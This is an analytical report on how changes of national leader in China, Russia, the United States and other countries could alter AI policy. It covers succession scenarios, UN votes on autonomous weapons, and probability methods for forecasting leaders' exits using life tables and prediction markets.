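A fourth term for Xi is by far the most likely outcome of the 2027 party congress. He could also hand over power, then or later, or he could die or become too ill to govern. The table gives the probable result for each part of China's AI policy. These judgements are based on which policies predate Xi and which depend on him.

| Part of the posture | Fourth term | Managed handover | Sudden death or incapacity |
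|---|---|---|---|
| Support for development | Continues towards the 2030 and 2035 goals | Continues | Continues under ministries and provinces |
| Control of exports | Remains a bargaining tool with Washington | Much the same | Existing controls stay; few new ones until a leader emerges |
| Rules for military use | Plans stay; fear of purges slows them | Same, especially if Xi keeps command of the army | Plans stay; authority over their use is uncertain |
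| Oversight of developers | Strict on content; another campaign against companies is possible | Same at first | Censorship stays; a new campaign is less likely |
| Agreements abroad | Depend on Xi's view of the United States | Xi's projects survive; the heir avoids large concessions | New promises stall; WAICO probably survives |

A fourth term for Xi would not guarantee steady policy. He cracked down on technology companies and then courted them within five years, and he imposed and suspended rare-earth controls within weeks. His choices about companies, chips and foreign deals could change again before 2032. Support for AI is less likely to change, because ministries have written their targets into plans that run to 2030. The number of people willing to bring him bad news may keep falling. Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution note that he has purged his own allies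 too, and warn that he may become more isolated.

A managed handover would probably start with the heir's appointment as a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission. Hu got that post three years before he took over the party, and Xi two years before. No civilian has held it since 2012, so appointing one would be a stronger signal than any speech. Xi might also give up the party leadership but keep command of the military, as Jiang did for almost two years after 2002. The heir would then run civilian AI policy, while Xi would still decide on weapons and, in practice, on any agreement about them.

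Ding's public statements suggest continuity, but only weakly. In October 2026 he told foreign executives and scholars that AI needed to be developed, applied and governed, and welcomed their support for WAICO, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). An ambitious deputy would say this whatever he believed, and Stalin's heirs changed their positions once they no longer needed them. A stronger reason to expect continuity is that Xi would choose his successor, which makes *d* small in *c* × *d*. But a successor who later gained supporters of his own could be gentler with private companies or spend less on chip independence without renouncing anything Xi had said.

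If Xi died suddenly, a small group would choose his successor. The general secretary must come from the Standing Committee, which has six members besides Xi, all of whom joined or stayed with his approval. The vice-president would become president, but that office has little power. Only one general, Zhang Shengmin, would remain on the Central Military Commission. Most autocratic regimes survive a leader's natural death, and China's survived Mao's, so the party would probably stay in power and keep its AI plans.

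Like Stalin's and Mao's heirs, Xi's successors would probably want to end the purges. That could help military AI, since officers would sign contracts and report failures more freely. Private companies could gain too, because contenders for power would want growth and business support. A large concession to Washington would be risky for a leader whose position was still insecure.

Xi's incapacity could be harder to manage than his death. The party has no public procedure for declaring its leader unfit, and colleagues who acted too early would be in danger if he recovered. Ministries would carry on with AI Plus and companies would keep releasing models, but decisions that only Xi can make would wait, including whether to lift an export ban, sign an agreement or let the armed forces use a new autonomous weapon. Foreign governments might not know for weeks that nobody could make these decisions.

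## How do Russia and other countries compare?

The United States and China differ in so many ways that comparing the two can't isolate the effect of regime type. Studies of dozens of countries come closer to isolating it. They suggest that regime type poorly predicts what governments write about AI, but better predicts when they buy AI to monitor their own people.

### What governments write and what they buy

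Commentators often divide the world into an American camp that favours innovation, a European camp that favours regulation and a Chinese camp in which the state directs development. In *How countries write their AI futures*, Antoine and Chalmers checked this division against the latest national AI strategies of 56 countries. They scored each strategy on eight themes (ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate) and grouped the countries with similar scores.

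| Group | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Growth-oriented, with stress on climate and data | United States, Australia, Britain, Sweden, Brazil, Bangladesh, Ethiopia |
| Balanced, with stress on ethics and regulation | France, Germany, Canada, South Korea, Mexico, Saudi Arabia |
| Balanced, with stress on the economy and public services | China, India, Japan, Estonia, Argentina, Singapore |
| Little on any theme | Finland, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

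None of these groups matches one of the three camps, and every group mixes democracies with at least one autocracy.

However, strategies are easy to write, and Saudi Arabia can publish as much about ethics as Germany without letting anyone challenge the police in court. GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, describes China, Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as sharing a state-led model that combines AI with military and surveillance capabilities. Both descriptions can be right, because GIGA is describing what governments do rather than what they publish.

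A country's group also depends on which document is used to classify it. Antoine and Chalmers classified the United States using Trump's 2025 Action Plan, and they note that his government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different group. A country can therefore change groups without changing its leader.

Trade is a more demanding test because buyers have to spend money. Ünver and Ertan (2022), in *Politics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, analyzed three datasets and found that China and the United States both sold AI to autocracies and democracies, whereas many researchers had argued that autocracies import it from China and democracies from the United States. A buyer's regime type helped predict American exports but not Chinese ones. Income per person and military spending were among the best predictors of who bought from the United States. More countries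 imported surveillance and policing AI from the United States than from China.

Their later study, *Democratization, state capacity and developmental correlates of international artificial intelligence trade* (2024), followed AI-importing countries from 2010 to 2020. The drift towards autocracy that others had blamed on Chinese AI also appeared in countries that bought American AI.

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition, reached a different conclusion. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import the technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. It also found none in imports of other advanced technologies from China, which makes a general preference for Chinese suppliers an unlikely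 explanation.

The same researchers found a similar pattern inside China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). Local governments bought more facial recognition after protests, and protests then became less common. People protest more on fine days, so the researchers used the weather to check whether the technology was responsible. Fine weather increased protests less in places that had already bought more of the technology.

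These results conflict with Ünver and Ertan's less than they seem to. Trade in AI as a whole includes products that any government or company might want, whereas facial recognition is especially useful to a ruler who fears protests. The finding is good evidence that regime type affects one use of AI, but not evidence of a leader effect. Almost any autocrat facing protests would have the same reason to buy facial recognition, so *d* in the formula *c* × *d* would be small.

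Competition between countries can also make different regimes behave alike. *Generative AI-Making and State-Making* (Wang, 2025) found that the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore all strengthened the state's ability to raise money, direct industry, provide services and gather information for AI. Wang chose only countries that had done this, so the study can't show what a government does without a rival. It attributes the effort to how sharply political elites perceive the rivalry. Two leaders could perceive the same rivalry differently, so individual leaders may still matter.

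### Votes on autonomous weapons

Governments also have to take positions on AI at the United Nations. Since 2023 Austria has led a yearly General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which calls for talks but creates no binding rules. Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the vote totals for 2023 and 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) gives those for 2025.

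| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |

Regime type explains little of how countries voted on the 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States and Israel voted against it alongside Russia, Belarus, Burundi and North Korea. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia abstained, but so did Argentina and Poland. Most of the world's autocracies voted in favour. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) lists Cuba, Kazakhstan and Venezuela among the sponsors, along with Ireland and Switzerland.

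A country's military situation is often a better guide to its vote than its regime type. In 2024 the countries that abstained included Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine, all of which have elected governments and reason to fear Russia. In 2025 the Assembly also voted on a demand that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. Six of the nine countries that opposed it have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea.

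The American vote changed with the president. Biden's government supported the resolution on autonomous weapons twice, and Trump's opposed it. The United States made the same switch on a separate resolution about military AI. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that American diplomats said the text could lead to a global regime "designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Under Kamala Harris, the United States would probably have kept voting yes.

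A changed vote alone is weak evidence of a leader effect. The published lists of countries that opposed or abstained in 2024 and 2025 differ for twelve countries, and in at least eight (Argentina, Burundi, Estonia, Fiji, India, Israel, Latvia and Ukraine) the same leader was in power for both votes. The wording of the resolution had also changed, which may explain some of the differences. The American case is more convincing because the United States switched on two resolutions and gave a reason that matched the new president's stated aims.

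The American position on a treaty, the more important question, hardly changed. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States "vigorously opposed" a mandate for treaty negotiations in 2024, under Biden. It opposed binding rules again under Trump in November 2026, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva. Trump changed how the United States voted on talks, but both presidents rejected the binding rules that the talks were meant to produce.

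In September, before the Geneva meeting, 128 countries accepted a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026) reports. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. Russia rejected the word "negotiate", according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

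The positions at the meeting, which Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) summarises from the Guardian's reporting, again cut across regime type:

| | Sought binding rules or were open to them | Resisted binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Democracies | Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Panama | United States, Israel, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea |
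| Autocracies | China, Iran | Russia |

The seven democracies on the left proposed the negotiations (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). None of them is a leading developer of military AI, while most of the countries on the right are large military powers or face a serious threat.

China is the exception, but it risked little by being open. Russia was certain to block a binding mandate, so China could look cooperative without having to accept limits on its own weapons. Russia and the United States wanted a similar result but behaved differently. Diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept, while the Russians were deliberately using up time.

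### Russia

Russia has the most personalist government of the three powers, and Vladimir Putin took an early interest in AI. In September 2017 he told schoolchildren that whoever led in the field would "become the ruler of the world". He issued decrees approving a national AI strategy in October 2019 and revising it in February 2024.

Russia's AI strategy depended less on Putin personally than his decrees suggest. The country's largest bank, state-controlled Sberbank, drafted much of it. The government then made Sberbank responsible for AI and assigned other advanced technologies to state firms such as the nuclear company Rosatom. Dozens of countries published AI strategies between 2017 and 2020, so another Russian president would probably have approved one too.

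The 2024 revision set modest targets. Russia was to increase its supercomputing power from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop in 2030. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) A single American supercomputer, Frontier, had already passed 1 exaflop in 2022. Russia was also to increase the number of people graduating in AI each year from about 3,000 to 15,500.

Putin's largest effect on Russian AI probably came from his invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 rather than from his AI policy. In response, the United States and its allies cut off sales of advanced chips, and Nvidia left the Russian market. That December, Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 technology specialists, a tenth of the total, had gone abroad and stayed there. Russia had other weaknesses, including little private investment, but no AI strategy could quickly make up for losing both chips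 and engineers. Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait damaged Iraq's nuclear programme in a similar way.

How much of this loss Putin personally caused depends on whether another leader would have invaded Ukraine. The obvious alternative is Dmitry Medvedev, the only other president since 2000. As president, he founded Skolkovo, a technology centre near Moscow, and tried to attract Western companies to it. But he also led Russia during its 2008 war with Georgia, and he has loudly supported the war in Ukraine. Putin reportedly consulted very few people before the 2022 invasion, and many senior officials seem to have learned of the decision only shortly beforehand. His personal effect therefore looks large, but this would be more certain if Medvedev were a known opponent of war.

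The war then created pressures that neither side's leader controlled. Both armies jam radio signals, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Russia and Ukraine responded with drones that use AI to follow a target on their own over the final stretch. They built much the same weapon for the same reason, even though Russia is a personalist autocracy and Ukraine has an elected president.

Sanctions have also limited Putin's options. At the end of 2024 he told the government and Sberbank to work with China on AI. Any Russian leader cut off from American chips would have had few other potential partners, and the partnership leaves Russia dependent on what China is willing to share.

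Putin's current term and Russia's AI strategy both end in 2030, and the constitution lets him run once more. If he died before then, the prime minister would become acting president and an election would follow within three months. His successor would probably come from the current elite, but a peaceful handover is less certain than in China, because highly personalised regimes more often collapse when the leader dies.

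Support for AI development would probably survive a change of president, since Sberbank and its rivals would still want contracts and Russia would still want its own technology. The armed forces would resist giving up autonomous drones that they consider effective. Russia had helped block a treaty on such weapons for years before the war, so a new president would be unlikely to accept strict limits, but could more easily accept the word "negotiate".

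A new Russian leader could change the country's AI prospects a great deal without changing its AI strategy, perhaps most of all by ending the war in Ukraine. If foreign governments then eased sanctions, Russian companies could buy better chips and some engineers might return. But those governments would decide, and they would be cautious about selling advanced hardware to an army that had just fought their partner.

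### New leaders, inherited strategies

Several other countries have already replaced a leader who had an AI strategy. Choosing cases by a fixed rule avoids picking only the dramatic reversals. In May 2024 the leaders of ten countries adopted a declaration on AI at a summit in Seoul. By the end of 2025, six of the ten countries had a new leader. Apart from the United States, they were:

| Country | Change of leader | What survived | What changed |
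|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer, July 2024 (new party) | AI Safety Institute; no general AI law | Institute renamed; supercomputer cancelled, then revived |
| Japan | Fumio Kishida to Shigeru Ishiba, October 2024, then Sanae Takaichi, October 2025 (same party) | Safety institute; mostly voluntary rules | An AI law without fines (2025) |
| Canada | Justin Trudeau to Mark Carney, March 2025 (same party) | Fund for computing power; safety institute | First AI minister; Trudeau's AI bill not revived |
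| Germany | Olaf Scholz to Friedrich Merz, May 2025 (new leading party) | European Union's AI Act; research programmes | New digital ministry; pressure to soften the AI Act |
| South Korea | Yoon Suk Yeol to Lee Jae-myung, June 2025 (new party) | AI law; goal of joining the world's top three | Much larger budget; AI textbooks lost official status |

All five countries kept supporting AI development, whether or not the governing party changed. Their leaders differed more over how much to spend and over particular projects.

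Starmer had a different support coalition from Sunak's, so the research on foreign policy gives some reason to expect a change in AI policy. Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, whereas Sunak had said he would not rush to regulate. But Starmer's government did not introduce a bill with such rules in its first eighteen months. British newspapers reported that ministers did not want to clash with Trump's government. If that is right, Trump's election affected British oversight of AI more than Britain's own change of government did.

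The Edinburgh supercomputer shows the risk of judging a new leader early. In August 2024 Starmer's ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million machine in Edinburgh, and said that Sunak's government had never set the money aside. In June 2025 they promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer in the same city. Three months into Starmer's term, a researcher would have recorded a clear break with Sunak instead of the delay that was apparent after a year.

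Starmer also relied on some of the same people as Sunak. Matt Clifford, who helped Sunak organise the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, wrote the action plan that Starmer adopted in January 2025. A Labour successor to Starmer depends on the same party and inherits the same plan, so there is less reason to expect a new direction than in 2024.

South Korea's change of leader was far more turbulent. Yoon declared martial law in December 2024, and the National Assembly impeached him eleven days later. Twelve days later, while Yoon was suspended from office, the Assembly passed a general AI law by 260 votes to 1. Lee's party held a majority in the Assembly and supported the bill, so he inherited a law that his own side had helped to write. The law took effect in January 2026.

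Lee promised 100 trillion won of public and private investment in AI, and his first budget roughly tripled government spending on it. Kim Moon-soo, the conservative runner-up, had promised an AI fund of the same size, so Korean spending would probably have risen under Kim too, though perhaps not by as much.

The textbooks are a clearer case. Yoon's government had introduced digital schoolbooks that used AI to adapt lessons to each pupil. The Assembly voted to strip them of official status in December 2024, but the acting president vetoed the bill. The Assembly passed it again in August 2025, and Lee let it become law. Kim would probably have defended the programme, so the election mattered. But Lee's party had opposed the textbooks before he became president, so the change came more from the new coalition than from Lee himself.

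Germany's chancellor has little power over AI rules made at the European level. Merz wanted lighter treatment for industrial AI, but changing the EU's AI Act requires the agreement of other governments and the European Parliament. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying some of the Act's requirements. Merz had pressed for such changes, but so had many companies and other governments.

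In Canada, Trudeau's AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when he suspended parliament before stepping down. Carney's AI minister declined to bring it back in full and promised a lighter approach. The Conservatives had opposed the bill, so it probably would not have been revived whoever won the election that April.

Five countries are too few to show how often AI policy survives a new leader. They are also not independent cases. All five are rich democracies allied with the United States, and their leaders changed within the same sixteen months. In that period Trump returned to office, China's DeepSeek alarmed Western governments and investment in AI rose sharply. The five governments may have made similar choices because they were reacting to the same events.

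None of the five can show what happens in an autocracy, so Vietnam was chosen separately. It published an AI strategy in 2021, and Nguyễn Phú Trọng, the Communist Party's general secretary, died in office in July 2024. His successor, Tô Lâm, kept the aim of becoming a leading AI country in Southeast Asia and pursued it harder. Within five months, the Politburo had adopted a resolution that made science and digital technology a top priority, and Lâm took charge of the committee overseeing it. Vietnam passed an AI law a year later.

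Lâm probably sped up the programme and gave it more authority, but he didn't choose its direction alone. Phạm Minh Chính, the prime minister at the time of the succession, had already courted Nvidia. Vietnam's Communist Party has usually shared power among several leaders, so its smooth succession is a poor guide to what would happen to AI policy in Russia.

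## How should a forecast allow for a change of leader?

Nobody can yet observe Russia's next president or that president's plans, but a forecaster can split the question of whether Russian AI policy will change into parts that are easier to estimate. For any country, the chance of a large policy change by a given date is

P(exit) × P(change if exit) + P(no exit) × P(change if no exit).

"Exit" means that the leader has left office by that date, and "change" means that policy on that date differs greatly from today's.

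Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leader has a 30 per cent chance of leaving within five years. Policy has a 50 per cent chance of changing if the leader goes and a 25 per cent chance if the leader stays. The forecast is

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.325.

If the leader were certain to stay, the probability of a reversal would be 0.25, so the possibility of a succession adds only 0.075. Cases in which the same person is still in charge account for 0.175 of the 0.325 total, or more than half. Forecasters often make the mistake of ignoring reversals within a leader's tenure, which here would give 0.15, less than half the correct figure.

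### A departure with a known date

The result is very different for an American president, because the constitution makes his departure almost certain. Suppose that Donald Trump has a 98 per cent chance of being out of office by January 2030, and keep the other numbers the same:

0.98 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.495.

Succession now adds 0.245, more than three times as much as before. The winner of the November 2028 election is still uncertain. If the two parties are equally likely to win, and a Democrat would make the change with probability 0.70 and a Republican with probability 0.30, the average probability is the 0.50 used above.

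Trump would leave office before the end of 2028 only through death, illness, resignation or removal. This forecast assumes a 0.12 chance of that. It also assumes that Vice-President JD Vance, who relies on much the same support coalition, would make the change with probability 0.30, compared with 0.25 for Trump. The result is 0.12 × 0.30 + 0.88 × 0.25, or about 0.26. Extending the deadline by thirteen months nearly doubles the forecast.

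People often neglect the deadline when they forecast whether a leader will fall. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that ordinary forecasters struggled to distinguish the chance that Syria's then president, Bashar al-Assad, would fall within six months from the chance that he would fall within twelve. In a similar experiment, ordinary forecasters gave his regime a 40 per cent chance of falling within three months and 41 per cent within six, although a steady risk of 40 per cent every three months would come to 64 per cent over six. The best forecasters gave 15 and 24 per cent, which is much closer to a steady risk.

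### How likely is the leader to leave?

Term limits are a good starting point for a forecast, but some leaders escape them. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite the political scientist Kristin McKie, who found that about a third of leaders who reached the end of their final term between 1975 and 2018 tried to get round the limit. About half of those failed, so roughly one leader in six succeeded. The American figure should be far lower, because amending the constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. The 2 per cent used above is an estimate based on judgement.

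A leader who has removed a term limit will probably stay in power for a long time. Of thirteen autocrats who extended their term limits between 1992 and 2009, twelve ruled for at least another decade or died in office. Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin have since extended theirs, and Putin can legally remain president until 2036.

Age sets a minimum for the risk of exit. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives the chance that an American man of each age will die within a year, based on deaths in 2023. Applied to the three leaders from early December 2026, it gives the following:

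| Leader | Age | Chance of dying within a year at that age | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 80 | 5.6% | 12% | Due to have left office |
| Xi Jinping | 73 | 2.9% | 6% | 17% |
| Vladimir Putin | 74 | 3.1% | 7% | 18% |

These are the risks for average American men. All three leaders have much better medical care, but they also face a risk of assassination, and an illness can end a leader's career without being fatal.

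A forecaster can estimate the risk of exits other than death from how similar leaders left power. Among personalist autocrats since 1992 who had ruled for at least twenty years and were 65 or older, half died in office, according to Kendall-Taylor and Frantz. The total risk of exit for such a leader is therefore about twice the risk of death. Putin has about a 0.82 chance of surviving to the end of 2031. Doubling the risk squares that probability, so he has about a 0.67 chance of still being in power then, and about a one in three chance of having left. The estimate is rough, because few leaders fit the description and fewer still were fighting a major war.

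In the same study, autocrats who were at least 65 and had ruled for at least twenty years ended up ruling for a median of 30 years. Putin has ruled for almost 27, but the difference of about three years is not a good estimate of how long he has left, because the median includes leaders who fell after 21 or 25 years, whom he has already outlasted.

For countries without such a close comparison, the usual source is Archigos, a dataset that records how and when national leaders gained and lost power. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) used it to count coups, revolts and other changes of leader that broke a country's rules. There were 45 between March 2001 and March 2014 in up to 168 countries, or about a 2 per cent chance per country per year. Classic military coups made up 35 per cent of these and mass protests 38 per cent. Most leaders leave in other ways.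 In Berry and Fowler's figures, a leader's average chance of losing office in a given year was 19 per cent.

Regime type affects how leaders lose power as well as how often. Coups ended only 10 per cent of the post-Cold War reigns that lasted twenty years or more, and were rarer still under highly personalist rulers. Those rulers were more likely to fall in a civil war (13 per cent) or to protests (20 per cent). A forecast for Russia that considers only a Kremlin coup therefore leaves out more likely ways for its leader to fall.

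### How well have models predicted exits?

Beger and colleagues tried to predict irregular changes of leader month by month. They combined seven models, each built around a different explanation, such as protest, inflation or unrest in neighbouring countries. Each model separately estimated whether a country was at risk and, if so, how soon a change would come. They then tested the combination on months they had not used to build it.

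During the test period, leaders changed irregularly in 8 country-months and did not in 3,764. The combined model classified 99.2 per cent of these country-months correctly, but predicting "no change" every time would have been right 99.8 per cent of the time. The AUC is a fairer measure. It is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen month with a change than to one without. The model's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. When Beger and colleagues set a threshold for raising an alarm, the model caught only about a quarter of the changes, and about half of its alarms came within six months of a change.

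Their forecasts of irregular leadership changes for April to September 2014 put Ukraine first, at 28 per cent, followed by Bosnia and Herzegovina at 19 per cent and Yemen at 10 per cent. Thailand was fifth, at 6 per cent, and its army seized power that May. This was a reasonable result. The 20 highest probabilities add up to about 1.2, which implies roughly one irregular change among those countries, but the model couldn't identify the country with any confidence. Russia's probability was 3 per cent, and China was not in the top 20.

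The team whose forecasts Ward and Beger (2017) describe went on to publish new ones regularly. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) reports that the team's highest probability for any country in the first half of 2015 was 5.8 per cent, for Burkina Faso. Yemen's was lower, yet rebels forced its president to resign that January. One such event can't prove a low probability wrong, but it does show that a forecast of a few per cent leaves a government unprepared when the leader falls.

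### Tournaments and markets

In the early 2010s an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament for human forecasters with more than 200 questions, including some on leadership turnover in Russia and Zimbabwe. It scored entrants by the Brier score, the squared gap between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A forecast of 0.05 scores 0.0025 if the event doesn't happen and 0.9025 if it does. The winning team's best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50 per cent in 86.2 per cent of daily forecasts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014).

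That result covers every topic, so it can't show how well the team predicted leaders' exits. Leaders usually stay in office for the few months that such a question covers, so anyone who always answers "no" will look good. The horizon is also a problem. In another class in the Edge (2015) series, Tetlock said the best forecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary ones were 80 days ahead, but the next American inauguration is almost 800 days away and a five-year forecast covers more than 1,800.

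Prediction markets give a continuously updated estimate of an event's probability. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens, so a price of 85 cents implies a probability of about 85 per cent. *Prediction markets had a great election night* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the markets correctly favoured Democrats to win both chambers of Congress in November 2026. But elections have fixed dates and plenty of polls, unlike coups or heart attacks, which can also remove a leader.

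China's next party congress has an approximate date, but there are no polls on its outcome. Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, opened a contract on the next general secretary on 27 November 2026. *Polymarket purge* (Feng, 2026) reports that the implied chance of Xi staying fell by almost ten points in about two weeks, to just under 85 per cent, while Premier Li Qiang's chance of replacing him rose to about 15 per cent. Much of the movement followed a post on X by someone claiming inside knowledge, who correctly named Zhang Guoqing as Shanghai's next party chief and also said that Li would replace Xi. Li's price more than doubled within a day. Specialists still expect a fourth term for Xi, and traders had bet only about $1.6 million on the congress.

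There is a statistical reason to think the price too low for Xi as well. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared 353 million trades on two markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, with what happened afterwards. Political prices on both sat too close to 50 per cent, so favourites won more often than their prices implied and long shots less often. Leaving out a small term for general bias, Le's correction is

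*P* ÷ (1 − *P*) = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)]^*b*,

where *p* is the price, *P* is the corrected probability and *b* measures how far traders squeeze prices towards the middle. For political contracts, *b* averaged about 1.45 on Polymarket. At a price of 0.85 the odds are 5.7 to 1, and raising them to the power 1.45 gives about 12 to 1, or 93 per cent. Li's 15 per cent shrinks to about 7. The correction comes from political contracts of many kinds, mostly on better-informed questions than this one, so it supports rounding Xi's chances up but not a precise figure.

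If Xi has a 93 per cent chance of keeping his post in 2027 and, based on the life table, about an 85 per cent chance of then surviving to the end of 2031, his chance of doing both is about 79 per cent. His chance of leaving by the end of 2031 is therefore about one in five, or slightly more after allowing for illness or a later removal.

A forecaster also has to check what counts as an exit under a contract. Michigan Public (2026) reports that traders put more than $54 million into a Kalshi contract on when Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader. He died in the war that began at the end of February 2026, but Kalshi settled the contract at the last price before his death, because a rule described in Finance Magnates' *US Military Action Against Iran Exposes Split Between Polymarket and Kalshi Models* prevented a death from settling it as a "yes". A contract with that rule excludes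 the most likely way for an old autocrat to leave power. Traders on Polymarket's version, which had drawn more than $115 million, spent days arguing over whether he had been "out" by 28 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026).

Some leaders also lose power with almost no warning to the public. Fortune reports that in January 2026 a Polymarket user made more than $400,000 on the American capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with a bet placed less than 24 hours before the operation.

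### How likely is policy to change?

Markets rarely offer odds on what a successor would do, so a forecaster has to use history and judgement to estimate the chance that AI strategy changes if the leader leaves and the chance that it changes if the leader stays. The best place to start is with the groups each leader relies on for support, since this factor has the strongest evidence behind it. The chance of change if the leader leaves should be higher if the likely successor relies on different groups, and only slightly above the chance if the leader stays if the successor comes from the same circle.

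Personalism can make a change in AI strategy more likely whether or not the leader is replaced. A ruler whom nobody can refuse may reverse himself at any time, and the next ruler may be equally free to do so. Personalism therefore doesn't always widen the gap between the chance of a change under the current ruler and the chance under a successor, and that gap determines how much succession adds to the forecast.

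Which part of a country's AI strategy is being forecast often matters more than the country's leader or regime type. The figures below are judgements about the United States in January 2030. They assume a 2 per cent chance that Trump is still president and equal chances of a Republican or a Democratic successor.

| Part of the posture | Chance of a large change if Trump stayed | Under a Republican successor | Under a Democratic successor | Forecast | Added by succession |
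|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for development | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Chip sales to China | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Stance towards agreements abroad | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.29 |

Trump has influenced chip sales more clearly than almost any other part of AI policy, but his departure adds nothing to a forecast of whether chip sales policy will change by 2030. He has changed course so often that the policy would probably look different by then even if he stayed. A leader can therefore have a large effect on a policy even when the prospect of a successor adds little to the forecast.

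P(change if no exit) depends on the legislature and ministers as well as on the leader's own changes of mind. The Democrats' victory in November 2026 means that Trump will face a hostile Congress from January 2027, which will make it harder for him to shape new AI laws and get his appointees confirmed. After the election, Polymarket traders thought Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was the cabinet member most likely to leave next, and a successor might have different views on military AI.

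A forecast can err by ignoring succession, but also by treating it as a clean break. Chatham House expects that Putin's successor would at first represent a coalition of elite groups that had chosen him to protect their interests. He would have to respect the bargain they had struck, and the early period might even resemble collective leadership. P(change if exit) should therefore be lower six months after a succession than five years after it. But the regime may not last five years. The political scientist Brian Taylor, quoted in Democracy Digest's *Russia's coming post-Putin power struggle*, says that 56 per cent of personalist autocracies experience regime change within five years of a ruler's death.

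Evidence on autocracies after wars shows how to compare the chance of change under a new leader with the chance under the old one. Re: Russia reports that five years after a war, democracy scores had risen by an average of over 7 points in countries with a new leader and slightly under 5 in those that had kept the old one. A forecaster who credited all 7 points to the new leader would exaggerate the effect about threefold. Even the 2-point difference may not be due to the new leader, since a lost war can both remove a ruler and discredit his system.

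### Two leaders at once

Many questions about AI depend on more than one leader. If two leaders each have a 70 per cent chance of staying until a given date, and their exits are independent, the chance that both stay is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. The chance that at least one leaves is therefore 0.51, even though each is likely to stay. With a third leader like them, the chance that all three stay falls to 0.34.

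If the exits are correlated, the chance that both leaders stay is 0.49 + 0.21*r*, where *r* is the correlation. With *r* = 0.3, it is about 0.55. For any *r*, it can't exceed 0.70, each leader's own chance of staying, or fall below 0.40.

Shared shocks make leadership changes in different countries positively correlated. A worldwide recession or a pandemic can weaken several governments in the same year, and unrest can spread across borders. In Beger and colleagues' model, the part based on contagion between neighbours had about two-thirds of the weight, although the estimated effect of neighbours' unrest just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A war between two countries can have the opposite effect if victory keeps one leader in power and defeat removes the other. One government may also remove another's leader directly, as the United States did in Venezuela.

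If Xi's and Putin's exits are independent, the rough estimates above give 0.79 × 0.67, or about a 53 per cent chance that both are still in power at the end of 2031. A crisis that hit both economies would make their exits less independent. This hardly matters for pairs that include Trump, because his term ends in January 2029 and he will almost certainly leave office then, whatever happens in Beijing or Moscow.

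### Who is in office in AI scenarios?

A detailed scenario about the future of AI needs national leaders, and the easiest choice is to keep today's in office. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is one of the best-known scenarios. In it, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027, and in October a small group of Americans decides whether to slow down. The leaders appear only as "the President" and "the General Secretary", and the same two people make the important choices throughout.

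That is reasonable for such a short timetable. Trump and Xi have about a 93 per cent chance of both living until October 2027, although the Chinese party congress due that autumn could replace Xi. But if the same events came two years later, a different American president would almost certainly be making the decision. The scenario's political forecast therefore depends heavily on its technological one, so a reader who accepts the story but expects slower progress should not simply move its dates.

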